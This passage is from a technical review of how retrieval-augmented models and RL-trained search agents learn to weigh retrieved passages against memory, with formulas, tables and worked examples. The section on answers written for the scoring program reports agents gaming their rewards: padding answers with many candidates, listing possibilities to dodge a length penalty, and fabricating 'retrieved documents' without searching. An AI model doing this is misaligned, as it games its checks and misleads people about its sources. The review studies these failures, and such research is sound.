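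A panel of language models supplied the verdicts for the training data. The panel received the question and one document at a time, with the document's address and date, but no label showing whether the question was answerable. The verdicts were therefore based on information that a model would also have when deployed. In a sample of 100 verdicts, 92 matched the majority view of three human reviewers.

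Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models on 862 main examples and tested them on 736 others, of which 128 had too little evidence for an answer. They measured refusals with an F1 score, which is high only if a model refuses most of the questions it should and few of the others. The score rose from at most 0.43 before training to at least 0.83 afterwards. Without fine-tuning, three models prompted to take notes on each document refused none of the 128.

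The researchers then trained two of the models on the same examples with the traces removed. These are the percentages with a 40-word prompt that doesn't mention the trace:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, answers only | Llama-3.1-8B, with traces | Qwen2.5-7B, answers only | Qwen2.5-7B, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal F1 | 79.6 | 93.4 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| Claims both supported and cited | 71.8 | 85.7 | 68.3 | 83.8 |
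| Responses that adopt the correct answer | 69.6 | 71.4 | 61.3 | 68.6 |

The traces clearly helped with refusals and citations, but the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the trace versions also trained on 27 or 48 extra examples and on separate exercises in predicting verdicts and conflict types.

It is less certain that the models base their decisions on the verdicts they write. Their verdicts agreed with the panel's only 74% to 87% of the time. When Mishra and colleagues put the panel's verdicts and key facts into the input, citations improved, but the average accuracy of the decision to answer or refuse changed by no more than 0.4 points. That accuracy was already between 93% and 98%, which left little room for improvement, but it should probably have changed more if the decision depended heavily on the verdicts.

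The models may have learned to refuse by recognising the style of Trust-Align, an existing collection that supplied both the test questions that called for a refusal and refusal examples for training. They did respond to the evidence to some extent, since the answerable questions they wrongly refused tended to have fewer supporting documents.

The study provides little evidence about credibility, because its verdicts concern relevance and support, and only 20 of the 943 training and validation examples involve misinformation. The trained version adopted the correct answer more often than the untrained version in seven of 12 combinations of model and prompt, which is close to the number expected by chance. Training made the models much better at recognising that an answer was missing, but not consistently better at finding the true one. Mishra and colleagues also left out conflicts between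 the documents and a model's memory.

### TRACE: learning from the answers in a debate

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, trained models on exactly those conflicts. Their method, TRACE, prepares its data in three steps:

1. The model that will be trained answers a question without any passages, which shows what it can recall.
2. It answers again with the passages. A stronger model, Qwen3-32B, criticises its facts and its choice of source, and the first model revises its answer. A third model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, decides when to stop, after at most five rounds.
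3. The method compares the answers from all rounds with the reference answer and sorts them into correct and incorrect ones. It keeps at most two incorrect answers per debate.

Each example also has a label showing which source supports the reference answer: "internal" for memory, "external" for the passages, or "both". These labels match three of the four cases in the first section's table. Huang and colleagues excluded the fourth, in which neither source is right, because they considered it closer to detecting unanswerable questions.

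This exclusion matters in practice, where no one can guarantee that either source is right. TRACE's training data contain no cases where the model should decline to answer, so if it rejects a false passage on a subject it knows little about, it will probably replace one wrong answer with another.

The training records contain the answers that came up in the debate but not the full transcript, because the researchers didn't want the model to imitate the language of debate. TRACE therefore avoids the risk of teaching explanations made up after the fact, but it also doesn't directly teach the model why a passage was unreliable.

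The training objective combines two losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. The cross-entropy loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The unlikelihood loss is high when it gives an incorrect answer from the debate a high probability:

- cross-entropy loss = average of −log *p*(next token of the correct answer)
- unlikelihood loss = average of −log(1 − *p*(next token of the incorrect answer))

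Suppose a false passage leads the model to give the wrong answer, "97 billion", a probability of 0.8 and the correct answer, "86 billion", a probability of 0.1. If each answer is a single token and we use natural logarithms, the cross-entropy loss is 2.30 and the unlikelihood loss is 1.61. If training reverses the two probabilities, the losses fall to 0.22 and 0.11. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the cross-entropy loss, so it doesn't specifically penalize "97 billion".

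Each example has a weight that sets how much it counts in training. For examples where only the model's memory is right, the weight shrinks if the loss is unusually high, so that these difficult examples don't distort what the model already knows. Huang and colleagues took this idea from Knowledgeable-R1, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model for relying on correct memory.

### Answers that stop too early

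Training on conflicts also made some models cut correct answers short, writing "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom" or "Fort Dear" for "Fort Dearborn". Exact match gives no credit for such answers, even though the model had apparently chosen the right source.

TRACE adds two further terms to the objective to prevent this. One gives more weight to the later tokens of an answer, and the other penalises the model for assigning probability to an ending before the answer is complete.

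### How TRACE performed

Most of the tests use ConFiQA, a collection that pairs questions with correct or altered passages. The table gives exact-match percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of scores are for the untrained model.

| Passages supplied | Question only | With passages | Fine-tuned on answers | Knowledgeable-R1 | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, single-step question | 31.7 | 74.4 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 86.9 |
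| Wrong, single-step question | 32.3 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 |
| Wrong at one step of several | 25.9 | 13.5 | 24.9 | 43.9 | 47.6 |
| In conflict with one another | 29.7 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 90.6 |
| Irrelevant, medical questions | 64.5 | 62.2 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 69.1 |

TRACE improved results with wrong passages without teaching the model to ignore correct ones. In the table, its lead over Knowledgeable-R1 was largest when passages contradicted one another, at about 14 points. On two sets of multi-step questions with correct passages, which aren't in the table, the lead was about 16 points. Huang and colleagues cite InstructRAG but don't include it in the comparison.

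The advantage over Knowledgeable-R1 was less consistent with Llama-3.1-8B. With that model, Knowledgeable-R1 scored higher when one of several steps was wrong (55.4% to 50.2%) and when the passages were irrelevant (49.6% to 48.0%). It also scored higher with both models on HotPotQA, which mixes useful passages with distracting ones.

Part of TRACE's lead over Knowledgeable-R1 has little to do with choosing sources. Averaged over six ConFiQA tests with Qwen, TRACE scored 65.5% and Knowledgeable-R1 scored 57.0%. Without the terms that discourage short answers, TRACE fell to 61.4%, losing about half of its lead. In one example, Knowledgeable-R1 answered "First Lady" and TRACE answered "First Lady of the United States". Both answers are essentially correct, but only the second is an exact match.

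The debate contributed less. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with the untrained model's own answers, with and without passages, the average fell from 65.5% to 62.8%. Scores fell by 3.2, 2.7 and 0.5 points on the three tests with wrong passages, and by 5.9 and 4.6 points on the two multi-step tests with correct passages. The debates therefore seem to have helped the model answer multi-step questions at least as much as they helped it resist falsehoods.

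With one wrong step among several, TRACE answered 47.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 25.9% for the untrained model answering from memory. The accurate parts of the passages may have helped, and so may more complete answers. The model could also have learned which answers tend to be correct in this collection, since several of the published questions follow the same pattern, such as asking what position the spouse of a country's leader holds. Testing the trained model without passages would help separate these explanations, but Huang and colleagues report that score only for the untrained model.

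The altered passages can also be easy to recognise. One question was about the native language of the head of government in Robert Evans's country. The passage wrongly described Evans as a Belgian citizen, linked Belgium with Narendra Modi and gave Modi's native language as Puerto Rican Spanish. Knowledgeable-R1 accepted the Belgian citizenship and answered "Dutch". TRACE rejected it and answered "English", and its only stated reason was its stored knowledge that Evans is a US citizen. A model can also learn to reject passages this garbled by detecting their inconsistencies, but that would not help with a fluent passage about 97 billion neurons.

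## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer

Unlike InstructRAG and TRACE, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward needs only questions and their reference answers as training text. *DeepSeek-R1* had already used such rewards to teach a model to reason at length before answering. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to search agents.

### One attempt at a question

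Each attempt starts with a prompt instructing the agent to reason whenever it gets new information, search if it lacks knowledge, and answer when it needs nothing more. The agent puts markers around its queries and final answer so that a program can recognise them. When the agent completes a query, the program pauses the agent, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the text. The agent then continues writing, and it can take at most four actions per question.

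Jin and colleagues give an example from an agent they had already trained, but attempts during training have the same form. The agent has to name the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born.

1. The agent notes that it has to identify the singer and searches for the fragrance. A Wikipedia passage names Britney Spears.
2. The agent searches for her birthplace, and a passage gives McComb, Mississippi.
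3. It searches for the location of McComb and finds a passage that describes it as a city in Pike County, Mississippi.
4. It answers "McComb, Mississippi".

A scoring program compares the answer with the reference answer. The two match exactly, so this attempt would earn a reward of 1 in training, while any other answer would earn 0. The searches, passages and reasoning don't affect the reward, so a lucky guess would have earned the same. A model trained in a similar way but without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

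As in the tests of TRACE, exact match sometimes scores a reasonable answer as wrong. When asked for the title of the rock band Weezer's debut album, the agent found a passage that described the album as self-titled and often called "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer", but the reference answer was "The Blue Album", so it scored 0.

### From rewards to updates

Training adjusts the model's weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

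objective = average reward − *β* × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. Jin and colleagues set its weight, *β*, to 0.001, so this term restrains the model only slightly.

To raise the average reward, the training program has to work out which attempts were better than expected. Jin and colleagues mostly used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), in which a second model learns to predict the reward. GRPO needs no second model, because the group of rollouts provides the comparison. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, trained their agents with GRPO and five rollouts per question. They calculate the advantage of rollout *i* from its reward *r* as follows:

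*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at the question about neurons in the human brain. Two end with the correct "86 billion" and three with the false "97 billion". With an exact-match reward, the five rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is about 0.49, which gives these advantages:

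- for each correct rollout, (1 − 0.4) / 0.49 = +1.22
- for each wrong rollout, (0 − 0.4) / 0.49 = −0.82

Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger, gives +1.10 and −0.73 instead.

Every token the agent wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, *A*. For each token, the program computes a ratio *ρ*, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. The token contributes the smaller of *ρA* and *ρ*′*A* to the objective, where *ρ*′ is *ρ* confined to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Making a token in a correct rollout more likely therefore increases the objective only until the token is 1.2 times as likely as when the agent wrote it, and making a token in a wrong rollout less likely increases the objective only until the token is 0.8 times as likely. These limits stop a single batch of attempts from changing the model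 too much.

An attempt's advantage depends on how the other attempts went. If only one of the five is correct, it gets +2 and the others get −0.5. If all five have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question. This is a serious limitation when a passage is false. If all five attempts copy the figure of 97 billion neurons from the page, they all earn 0, and the update doesn't discourage copying. The agent can learn to reject the page only if at least one attempt happens to reject it and then gives the right figure.

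GRPO is simpler than PPO but was less stable in Jin and colleagues' experiments. It learned faster at first, but its reward collapsed after many steps. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the agents averaged 35.0% across seven sets of questions when trained with GRPO and 43.1% with PPO. With the instruction-tuned version, GRPO did slightly better, averaging 39.6% to PPO's 38.5%.

### Keeping the passages out of the loss

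By the end of an attempt, the text contains both the agent's own words and the passages that the program added. Without a correction, the update would train the agent as if it had written all of the text. After a successful attempt at the question about Curious, the agent would become more likely to write Wikipedia's description of the perfume, with its notes of magnolia and golden pear. After a failed attempt, it would become less likely to write the passages the search had returned. Neither change would improve the agent's searches or answers.

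Jin and colleagues therefore mask the passages. The program assigns 1 to each token the agent wrote and 0 to each token from the search engine, and only the tokens with a 1 count in the update. Chen and colleagues do the same, and Self-RAG also masks the passages in supervised fine-tuning.

With PPO and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, masking raised the average score from 34.3% to 43.1% and helped on all seven sets. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it raised the average from 26.2% to 30.3%, although the unmasked agent did slightly better on two sets where both versions scored below 11%. Jin and colleagues report these comparisons only for PPO, so the benefit could differ with GRPO.

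Masking keeps the update from training the agent to produce the passages, but it doesn't teach the agent to doubt them. The passages stay in the agent's input and influence everything it writes next. If the agent reads "97 billion", writes that the passage answers the question and gives that figure as its answer, the update excludes the passage but still includes the agent's reasoning and answer. The reward then determines whether training strengthens or weakens the agent's habit of accepting what it reads.

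### Four agents and their rewards

Other researchers developed similar agents at about the same time. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, added a preliminary stage that rewards searching. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, replaced the search engine during training with a language model. All four methods mask the retrieved text. They differ in these ways:

| | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher | ReSearch | ZeroSearch |
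|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer | Exact match | F1 | F1 | F1 |
| Reward for format | None | −2 if wrong | 0.1 if right and F1 is 0 | None |
| Source of passages in training | 2018 Wikipedia | 2019 Wikipedia | 2018 Wikipedia | A language model |
| Training questions | Natural Questions and HotPotQA | 8,148 from HotPotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA | 19,938 from MuSiQue | Natural Questions and HotPotQA |
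| Default algorithm | PPO | Reinforce++ | GRPO | REINFORCE |

The F1 score gives an answer partial credit for the words it shares with the reference answer. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. MuSiQue contains questions that link two to four facts.

R1-Searcher's preliminary stage uses 350 questions and does not reward correct answers. An attempt earns 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for using the right format. Song and colleagues found that without this stage, their Llama agent answered from memory and never searched. Their method therefore does not rely only on outcome rewards, since it first rewards the agent for searching.

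Sun and colleagues replaced the search engine because training can require hundreds of thousands of searches, which are expensive, and because developers can't control the quality of the documents a real search engine returns. To build the replacement, they had a model answer questions with a real search engine and saved its queries and the documents it found. A language model labelled each document "useful" if it contained enough information to answer its query and "noisy" if it didn't. The researchers then fine-tuned a model to write either kind of document, depending on which label appears in its prompt. The prompt also includes the original question and its correct answer.

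The share of noisy documents rises during training. At step *i* of *m*, the probability of a noisy document is:

*p* = *p*(start) + [(4^(*i*/*m*) − 1) / 3] × [*p*(end) − *p*(start)]

Only a third of the increase in probability comes in the first half of the schedule. With Qwen2.5-3B, this schedule gave an average score of 34.5%, compared with 32.6% when half of the documents were noisy throughout.

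### What the agents gained

The table shows exact-match percentages on questions that require several facts. The agents are trained versions of the base Qwen2.5-7B model, and "plain retrieval" means adding search results to the question without special training. Bamboogle is a set of 125 handwritten two-step questions. The three studies used different search set-ups, so the results are best compared within each pair of rows.

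| | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 study: plain retrieval | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| ReSearch study: plain retrieval | 31.9 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 44.7 | 21.7 | 43.2 |
| ZeroSearch study: plain retrieval | 25.8 | 23.2 | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| ZeroSearch | 32.0 | 34.0 | 18.0 | 33.3 |

These gains are substantial and extend to questions unlike those in training. ReSearch's agent trained only on MuSiQue but also improved on the other three sets. Song and colleagues report a similar pattern with Llama-3.1-8B. With GPT-4o-mini judging the answers, accuracy rose from 39.8% with plain retrieval to 74.6% on HotPotQA, and from 9.8% to 28.2% on MuSiQue, which was not in the training data.

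Search itself accounts for much of the improvement. Jin and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning but no search engine, and it averaged 27.6% on their seven sets, compared with 43.1% for the search agent.

ZeroSearch's agent averaged 40.9% on the same seven sets, slightly above the 39.5% of a Search-R1 agent trained with a real search engine. Both agents used Google during the test. ZeroSearch's largest lead was on PopQA (60.4% to 54.6%), and it trailed on three of the seven sets, although Sun and colleagues describe their method as consistently better. An agent can evidently learn to use a search engine without training with one, at least for questions with short factual answers.

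### Answers written for the scoring program

Agents also learned to raise their rewards without answering better, in ways that depended on the scoring rule. This table shows how four rules would score different answers to the question about Curious. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the agent's answer.

| Answer | Exact match | Contains the reference answer | Recall | F1 |
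|---|---|---|---|---|
| "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "McComb" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| "Jackson, Mississippi" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 20-word list of ten places, including "McComb, Mississippi" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |

In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that their agent wrote very long answers to increase its chance of including the correct one. They attribute this to an exact-match reward, but a strict exact match would give such answers 0, so their rule was probably closer to the one in the third column. They switched to F1, which falls as an answer gets longer.

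Song and colleagues found the same problem when they rewarded any answer that contained the reference answer. They then trained the same model with each of three rewards and measured how often its answers contained the reference answer. The average across three sets of questions was 60.6% with F1, 59.5% with the containment rule and 39.7% with exact match. They conclude that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions, but Search-R1 trained successfully with it, so strictness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Song and colleagues' version also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, which may have contributed to the low score.

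Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MASKSEARCH*, needed two attempts to fix the problem. Their agents first practise on Wikipedia paragraphs with one to four missing names, dates or other details, which they have to find by searching. Half of the reward is for the format and half is for the answer. The researchers initially measured the answer by recall, and the agent learned to pad its answers with irrelevant information. They then added a penalty for length:

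answer reward = recall − 0.2 × log₂[answer length / (8 × reference length)]

The logarithm counts as 0 if it is negative and as 4 if it is larger than 4. An answer can therefore be up to eight times as long as the reference answer without losing any reward. For a two-word reference answer, an agent could list eight two-word candidates without a penalty. Wu and colleagues observed shorter answers with this rule, but the agent still gamed it by listing possibilities.

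In the final version, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with the reference answer and gave it 0 or 1. This agent scored 34.71 points higher than the one trained on recall and 19.48 points higher than the one with the length penalty. These figures appear to come from the same judge that supplied the rewards, which gives the final version an advantage, though the other two agents' long answers were a real defect. With the judge's reward, the practice stage raised a Qwen2.5-7B agent's average recall on six question sets from 67.7% to 71.0%.

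F1 discourages padding but can give partial credit to false answers. "97 billion" shares one of its two words with "86 billion", so it earns half the full reward. Suppose four attempts in a ReSearch group answer "97 billion" and the fifth uses the correct format but declines to answer. The rewards are 0.5 for each of the four and 0.1 for the fifth, which gives advantages of +0.5 and −2. The update would make the agent more likely to repeat the false figure and much less likely to abstain. Exact match would give all five attempts 0 and leave the agent unchanged.

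In another trick that Song and colleagues observed, some agents wrote their own "retrieved documents", with the right markers, without sending a query to the search engine. The researchers changed the format rules to penalise this. Although a program can easily detect a document that no search returned, a format check can't show whether an agent has misstated the contents of a real one.

### What the training searches could teach

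Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ReSearch trained their agents to search copies of Wikipedia, and nearly all the training questions came from datasets built on Wikipedia or its sister database, Wikidata. The passages and the reference answers therefore tended to agree. If a dataset had taken its reference answer from a mistaken Wikipedia article, the agent would have earned its reward by repeating the mistake.

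An agent can still learn a lot in this setting about judging whether evidence is relevant and complete. It can learn to tell when it has found every fact the question requires, to check whether a passage concerns the right person, and to choose which query to try next. But it has almost no reason to learn to judge credibility, because training passages that were on the subject and contained an answer were usually right.

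ZeroSearch controlled the quality of its documents, but it labelled a document "noisy" when it didn't contain enough information to answer the query. A noisy document might also include a false statement, but neither the label nor the training schedule distinguishes falsehoods from missing information. The agent mainly practised searching again after a poor result.

Bad search results may also teach an agent to rely less on passages in general. When Jin and colleagues gave their agent five passages per search instead of three, its average score fell from 43.1% to 40.0%. They suggest, but didn't test, that the extra passages were often irrelevant and discouraged the agent from using retrieved text. If they are right, the agent would be misled by fewer false passages but would also ignore some accurate ones.

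Search-R1's reward also gave the agent no incentive to abstain when it had found too little evidence. A wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so guessing is the better strategy even when the chance of being right is tiny. One question was which award an expansion of the article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" had been a finalist for. The agent searched three times, each time retrieved passages about the original article, and answered "National Magazine Award". The correct answer was the Pulitzer Prize.

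Song and colleagues tested their agent on the live web. Its score on Bamboogle was 18.2% higher with Google results, which GPT-4o-mini summarised first, than with the Wikipedia copy, so the agent could use web pages it hadn't been trained on. But the test measured only whether its answers were correct, not how it responded when a page contained false information.

### Signs that agents check their work

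Jin and colleagues describe the third search in the Curious example as self-verification, because the agent already had enough information to answer. The search confirmed that McComb is in Mississippi, but it didn't check whether Spears was born there. If the second passage had given the wrong town, a search for that town's location would have confirmed the wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues report a clearer case of self-correction. An agent had to find out who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's political party operates. Its first search returned passages about an artist named Martín Ramírez. The agent wrote "I made a mistake" and tried a more specific query. Nobody had trained it to write such remarks. It was right to reject the passages, but it did so because they concerned a different person, so the problem it had detected was one of relevance.

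After the second search in the same attempt, the agent stated that Ramírez Pech belonged to Mexico's Labor Party, although the excerpts that Chen and colleagues print don't mention him. The search had returned several passages about Mexican politics, and any Mexican party would have led to the correct answer, Andrés Manuel López Obrador. The attempt therefore earned full credit, and the update reinforced the unsupported claim along with the useful correction. In one of the Search-R1 examples, an agent made a similar unsupported claim about the cast of a Sam Peckinpah film and named the wrong director. An outcome reward discourages such claims only when they lead to a wrong answer.

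R1-Searcher compares how two agents answered a question about when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The agent trained by supervised fine-tuning assumed from memory that the last king was George III. It searched only for the date of his death and treated the result as confirmation that he was the last. The agent trained by reinforcement learning first searched for the last king, found William IV and then looked up when he died. Averaged over three sets of questions, the Qwen agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 60.6% and the fine-tuned one 50.1%.

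These examples are all individual cases that the researchers chose to illustrate their methods. None of the papers reports how often agents check a claim against a second source, or whether training made such checks more common. The Hanover example is the best evidence of a change in how an agent handles evidence, since the agent looked up a fact that the other agent had taken from memory. But it accepted what it found without looking for a second source, so it would have named the wrong king if the passages had been incorrect.

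## How a model can earn the reward without judging its sources

R1-Searcher's agent didn't look for a second source, but it still named the right Hanoverian king because the passages it retrieved were accurate. Its reward could have taught it either to judge sources or just to repeat what it read. The extra reward a model gets from judging sources rather than repeating them depends on how often the passages and the model's memory are right.

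### What judgement adds to the reward

Suppose a model gets one passage per question and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Let *c* be the share of questions for which the passage is right and *m* the share for which memory is right, and assume that the two are independent. Three policies, or rules for choosing an answer, then earn these average rewards:

- always follow the passage: *c*
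- always answer from memory: *m*
- choose correctly between them: 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*)

A model that chooses correctly fails only when both sources are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*). The numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Training questions | *c* | *m* | Follow the passage | Answer from memory | Choose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages mostly right, memory weak | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
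| Each right half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Screened so that memory is always right | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Screened so that memory is always wrong | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

When the passages are mostly accurate, perfect judgement scores only three points higher than copying. The difference is *m*(1 − *c*), the share of questions that memory gets right and the passages get wrong. It would be smaller if memory and the passages tended to be right about the same questions, as they probably are when both draw on Wikipedia. When *c* and *m* are both one half, the difference is 25 points.

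The last two rows show how screening questions can remove the advantage. Researchers who study deference often keep only questions that the model can answer unaided, so that they can test whether it abandons a correct answer. That is sensible for a test, but a model trained on such questions could earn the full reward by ignoring every passage. Other researchers do the opposite so that the model has to read the passages. RULER-HotpotQA, a long-document test used in *ConvMem* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), excludes questions that base models could already answer reliably from memory. Training on questions like these rewards copying from the passages about as well as judging them.

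A model also has to pass through mediocre judgement on the way to good judgement, and mediocre judgement can earn less than copying. Suppose that when exactly one source is right, the model picks it with probability *a*, whichever source it is. Its average reward is:

*cm* + *a* × [*c*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *c*)]

In the table's top row, this comes to 0.27 + 0.66*a*. A model that settles 80% of these disputes correctly earns about 0.80, ten points less than one that copies everything. It must settle more than 95% correctly to earn more than the copying model. In the second row, any accuracy above 50% is an improvement. A cautious model could avoid the loss by following the passage unless it had a very good reason not to, but in the top row, using that exception would earn it a reward on only three questions in a hundred.

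These calculations all assume that abstaining earns nothing. A reward for abstaining would also create an incentive to detect when both sources are wrong.

### Recalled and copied answers get the same update

Suppose an agent is given an accurate passage and makes five attempts at the question about neurons in the human brain. Two attempts copy "86 billion" from the passage, one recalls the figure without using the passage, and two misread the passage and answer wrongly. GRPO gives each of the three correct attempts an advantage of +0.82 and each of the two wrong ones −1.22. The update reinforces each correct attempt equally, whether it copied or recalled the figure, but copying gets twice as much reinforcement in total because it occurred twice.

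*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can form a hypothesis entirely from memory, search only to confirm it and still earn a high reward. Its record would look like research, with queries, passages and reasoning, even though the passages did not influence the answer.

Training can produce an agent that always searches or one that never does. *AdaSearch* (2025) re-evaluated the released version of Search-R1 and found that it searched on every question, including those it could have answered from memory. The same base model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine was better at recognising when memory was enough, but it answered fewer questions correctly. R1-Searcher's Llama agent never searched when trained without the preliminary reward for searching. An agent that always searches doesn't necessarily believe every passage,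 but neither Search-R1 nor the Llama agent had learned to decide case by case whether to search.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied models that have several ways to solve a problem. They count two attempts as the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and attempt length, GRPO and two related algorithms will probably concentrate nearly all the probability for a question on a single strategy. In their maths experiments, accuracy eventually collapsed under five versions of the training and in two families of models. The proof doesn't establish which strategy survives, and none of the experiments involved retrieval. If the result carries over to retrieval, a model that starts out able to answer both from retrieved sources and from memory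 could end up relying on only one of them.

The problem also arises outside retrieval. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that a reward compresses many goals into one number, so different behaviours get the same score. They call such behaviours an equivalence class and give the example of a flawed checker that scores a valid proof and a fabricated argument alike. Under an outcome reward, correct answers fall into one such class whether the model read, recalled or guessed them. The researchers hypothesise that training favours whichever behaviour in the class is easiest to produce.

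Copying doesn't quite fit their definition of reward hacking, in which the reward rises while performance on the real goal gets worse. Copying helps with both the reward and the real goal until someone uses the model with a less accurate collection of documents.

### Groups in which every attempt earns the same reward

With GRPO, every advantage is zero when the attempts at a question all succeed or all fail. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large reinforcement-learning system, reports that the number of questions with only correct attempts kept growing during training, leaving fewer questions the model could still learn from.

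Copying is hard to unlearn because once a model copies the passage in every attempt, the rewards no longer change its behaviour, whether the passage is true or false.

The system described in *DAPO* removes questions that the model's attempts get all right or all wrong, and samples others until the batch is full. This saves computing time, since the removed questions would have no effect on training. When the model is learning to judge sources, though, the filter also discards questions with false passages that fool the model on every attempt, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

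The alternative is to keep sampling the same question until both a right and a wrong answer turn up. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts when each is right with probability *p*:

expected attempts = 1 / [*p*(1 − *p*)] − 1

When *p* is one half, this takes three attempts on average. If the agent rejects the false figure of 97 billion neurons and gives the correct figure in one of ten attempts, this takes about ten. If it succeeds in only one of fifty, this takes about fifty, and a group of five attempts would contain a correct answer only about 10% of the time.

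Yang and colleagues tried to get a signal from such groups by borrowing a comparison from elsewhere. Their program also runs attempts at the same question with a clean collection, and mixes the average reward from those attempts into the baseline for the collection with false claims. If every attempt in the altered collection earns *r* and the clean attempts average *k*, each gets this advantage:

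*A* = −*η* × (*k* − *r*)

Here *η* is the weight of the clean attempts in the baseline. With *η* at 0.35, *k* at 0.6 and *r* at −0.1, the advantage is about −0.25, so the update discourages copying even though every attempt copied. In practice, including the clean attempts made little difference. With them, deference was 12.8% instead of 14.3% when the collection held one copy of a false claim, and 31.5% instead of 28.9% when it held eight. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, and Yang and colleagues left the comparison with clean attempts out of their default method.

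### Base rates and case-by-case judgement

A model that copies passages because copying has usually worked has learned a base rate, which is how often passages are right overall. It is as likely to copy the Reddit comment about glue as an encyclopedia entry. Training on a collection full of falsehoods could instead teach it that passages are often wrong, and it would then reject accurate ones too. If the model judged case by case, how much it relied on a passage would depend on that passage and the other evidence available.

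A test that contains only false passages can make a model that rejects passages at random look like one that judges them. If one model rejects half of all passages at random, and another rejects 50% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones, both get the same score on that test. A better test includes true passages and measures how much more often a model follows them than false ones. The difference is zero for the random model and 45 percentage points for the other.

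A model might also fall between the two by following its memory on famous subjects, where it is usually right, and the passages on obscure ones. This requires some estimate of how reliable its memory is, and it would protect the model from many falsehoods about well-known facts. But the model would be assessing its memory rather than the passage, so it would have no protection against a false claim planted about an obscure town.

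### Tests that separate them

Researchers can distinguish these policies by changing the conditions between training and testing. The table shows what each policy should do in three tests.

| Test | Follows every passage | Always answers from memory | Judges each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| More false passages than in training | Accuracy falls one for one | No change | Accuracy falls more slowly |
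| Conflicting passages about facts it can't know | Has no basis for choosing | Can't answer | Prefers the better-supported passage |
| True and false claims in the same wording | Accepts both | Ignores both | Looks for evidence beyond the claim |

Copying is hard to detect under training conditions, when most passages are right, but becomes obvious when more of them are false. Suppose a model's memory is right for 30% of questions, as in the first example. If the share of right passages falls from 90% to 50% and then to 25%, a copying model's accuracy falls to the same percentages. A model that judged passages perfectly would score 93%, 65% and 47.5%, so its advantage over copying would grow from three points to 22.5.

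Varying the share of wrong passages during training tests whether a model's trust simply tracks the mix it was trained on. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), the paper on Knowledgeable-R1, argues that its model learned more than the base rate of wrong passages, although the model's accuracy when given wrong passages rose from 17% to 44% as their share in training rose from 1% to 50%.

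A model can't answer questions about invented people and places from memory, so any success has to come from the text. A single passage still can't show whether the model judges its sources, because if memory is always wrong, copying the passage earns as much reward as judging it perfectly. The task needs at least two conflicting passages or a reward for abstaining. Schuster and colleagues' pairs of conflicting tables about fictional subjects meet this condition.

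Another test is to change a real fact. Yang and colleagues edited the main passage for each question so that it stated a different answer, and counted the new answer as correct. A model that only followed passages should do about as well as before, and one that only used memory should fail. Search-R1's accuracy fell from 24.1% to 15.0% on one set of questions and from 28.5% to 19.3% on another. The drop suggests that Search-R1 relied partly on memory, though it may also have found the old answer on other pages.

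**Equal wording for true and false claims.** False passages often differ from true ones in style, as the garbled passage about Robert Evans and Narendra Modi did, and a model can learn the style instead of assessing the claim. Yang and colleagues therefore gave true and false claims the same wording except for the answer. They then trained a simple classifier, which uses only word frequencies, to tell the two apart. Given one true and one false claim at random, it ranked them correctly 60% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The matched claims therefore still differed slightly in their words, presumably in the answers themselves.

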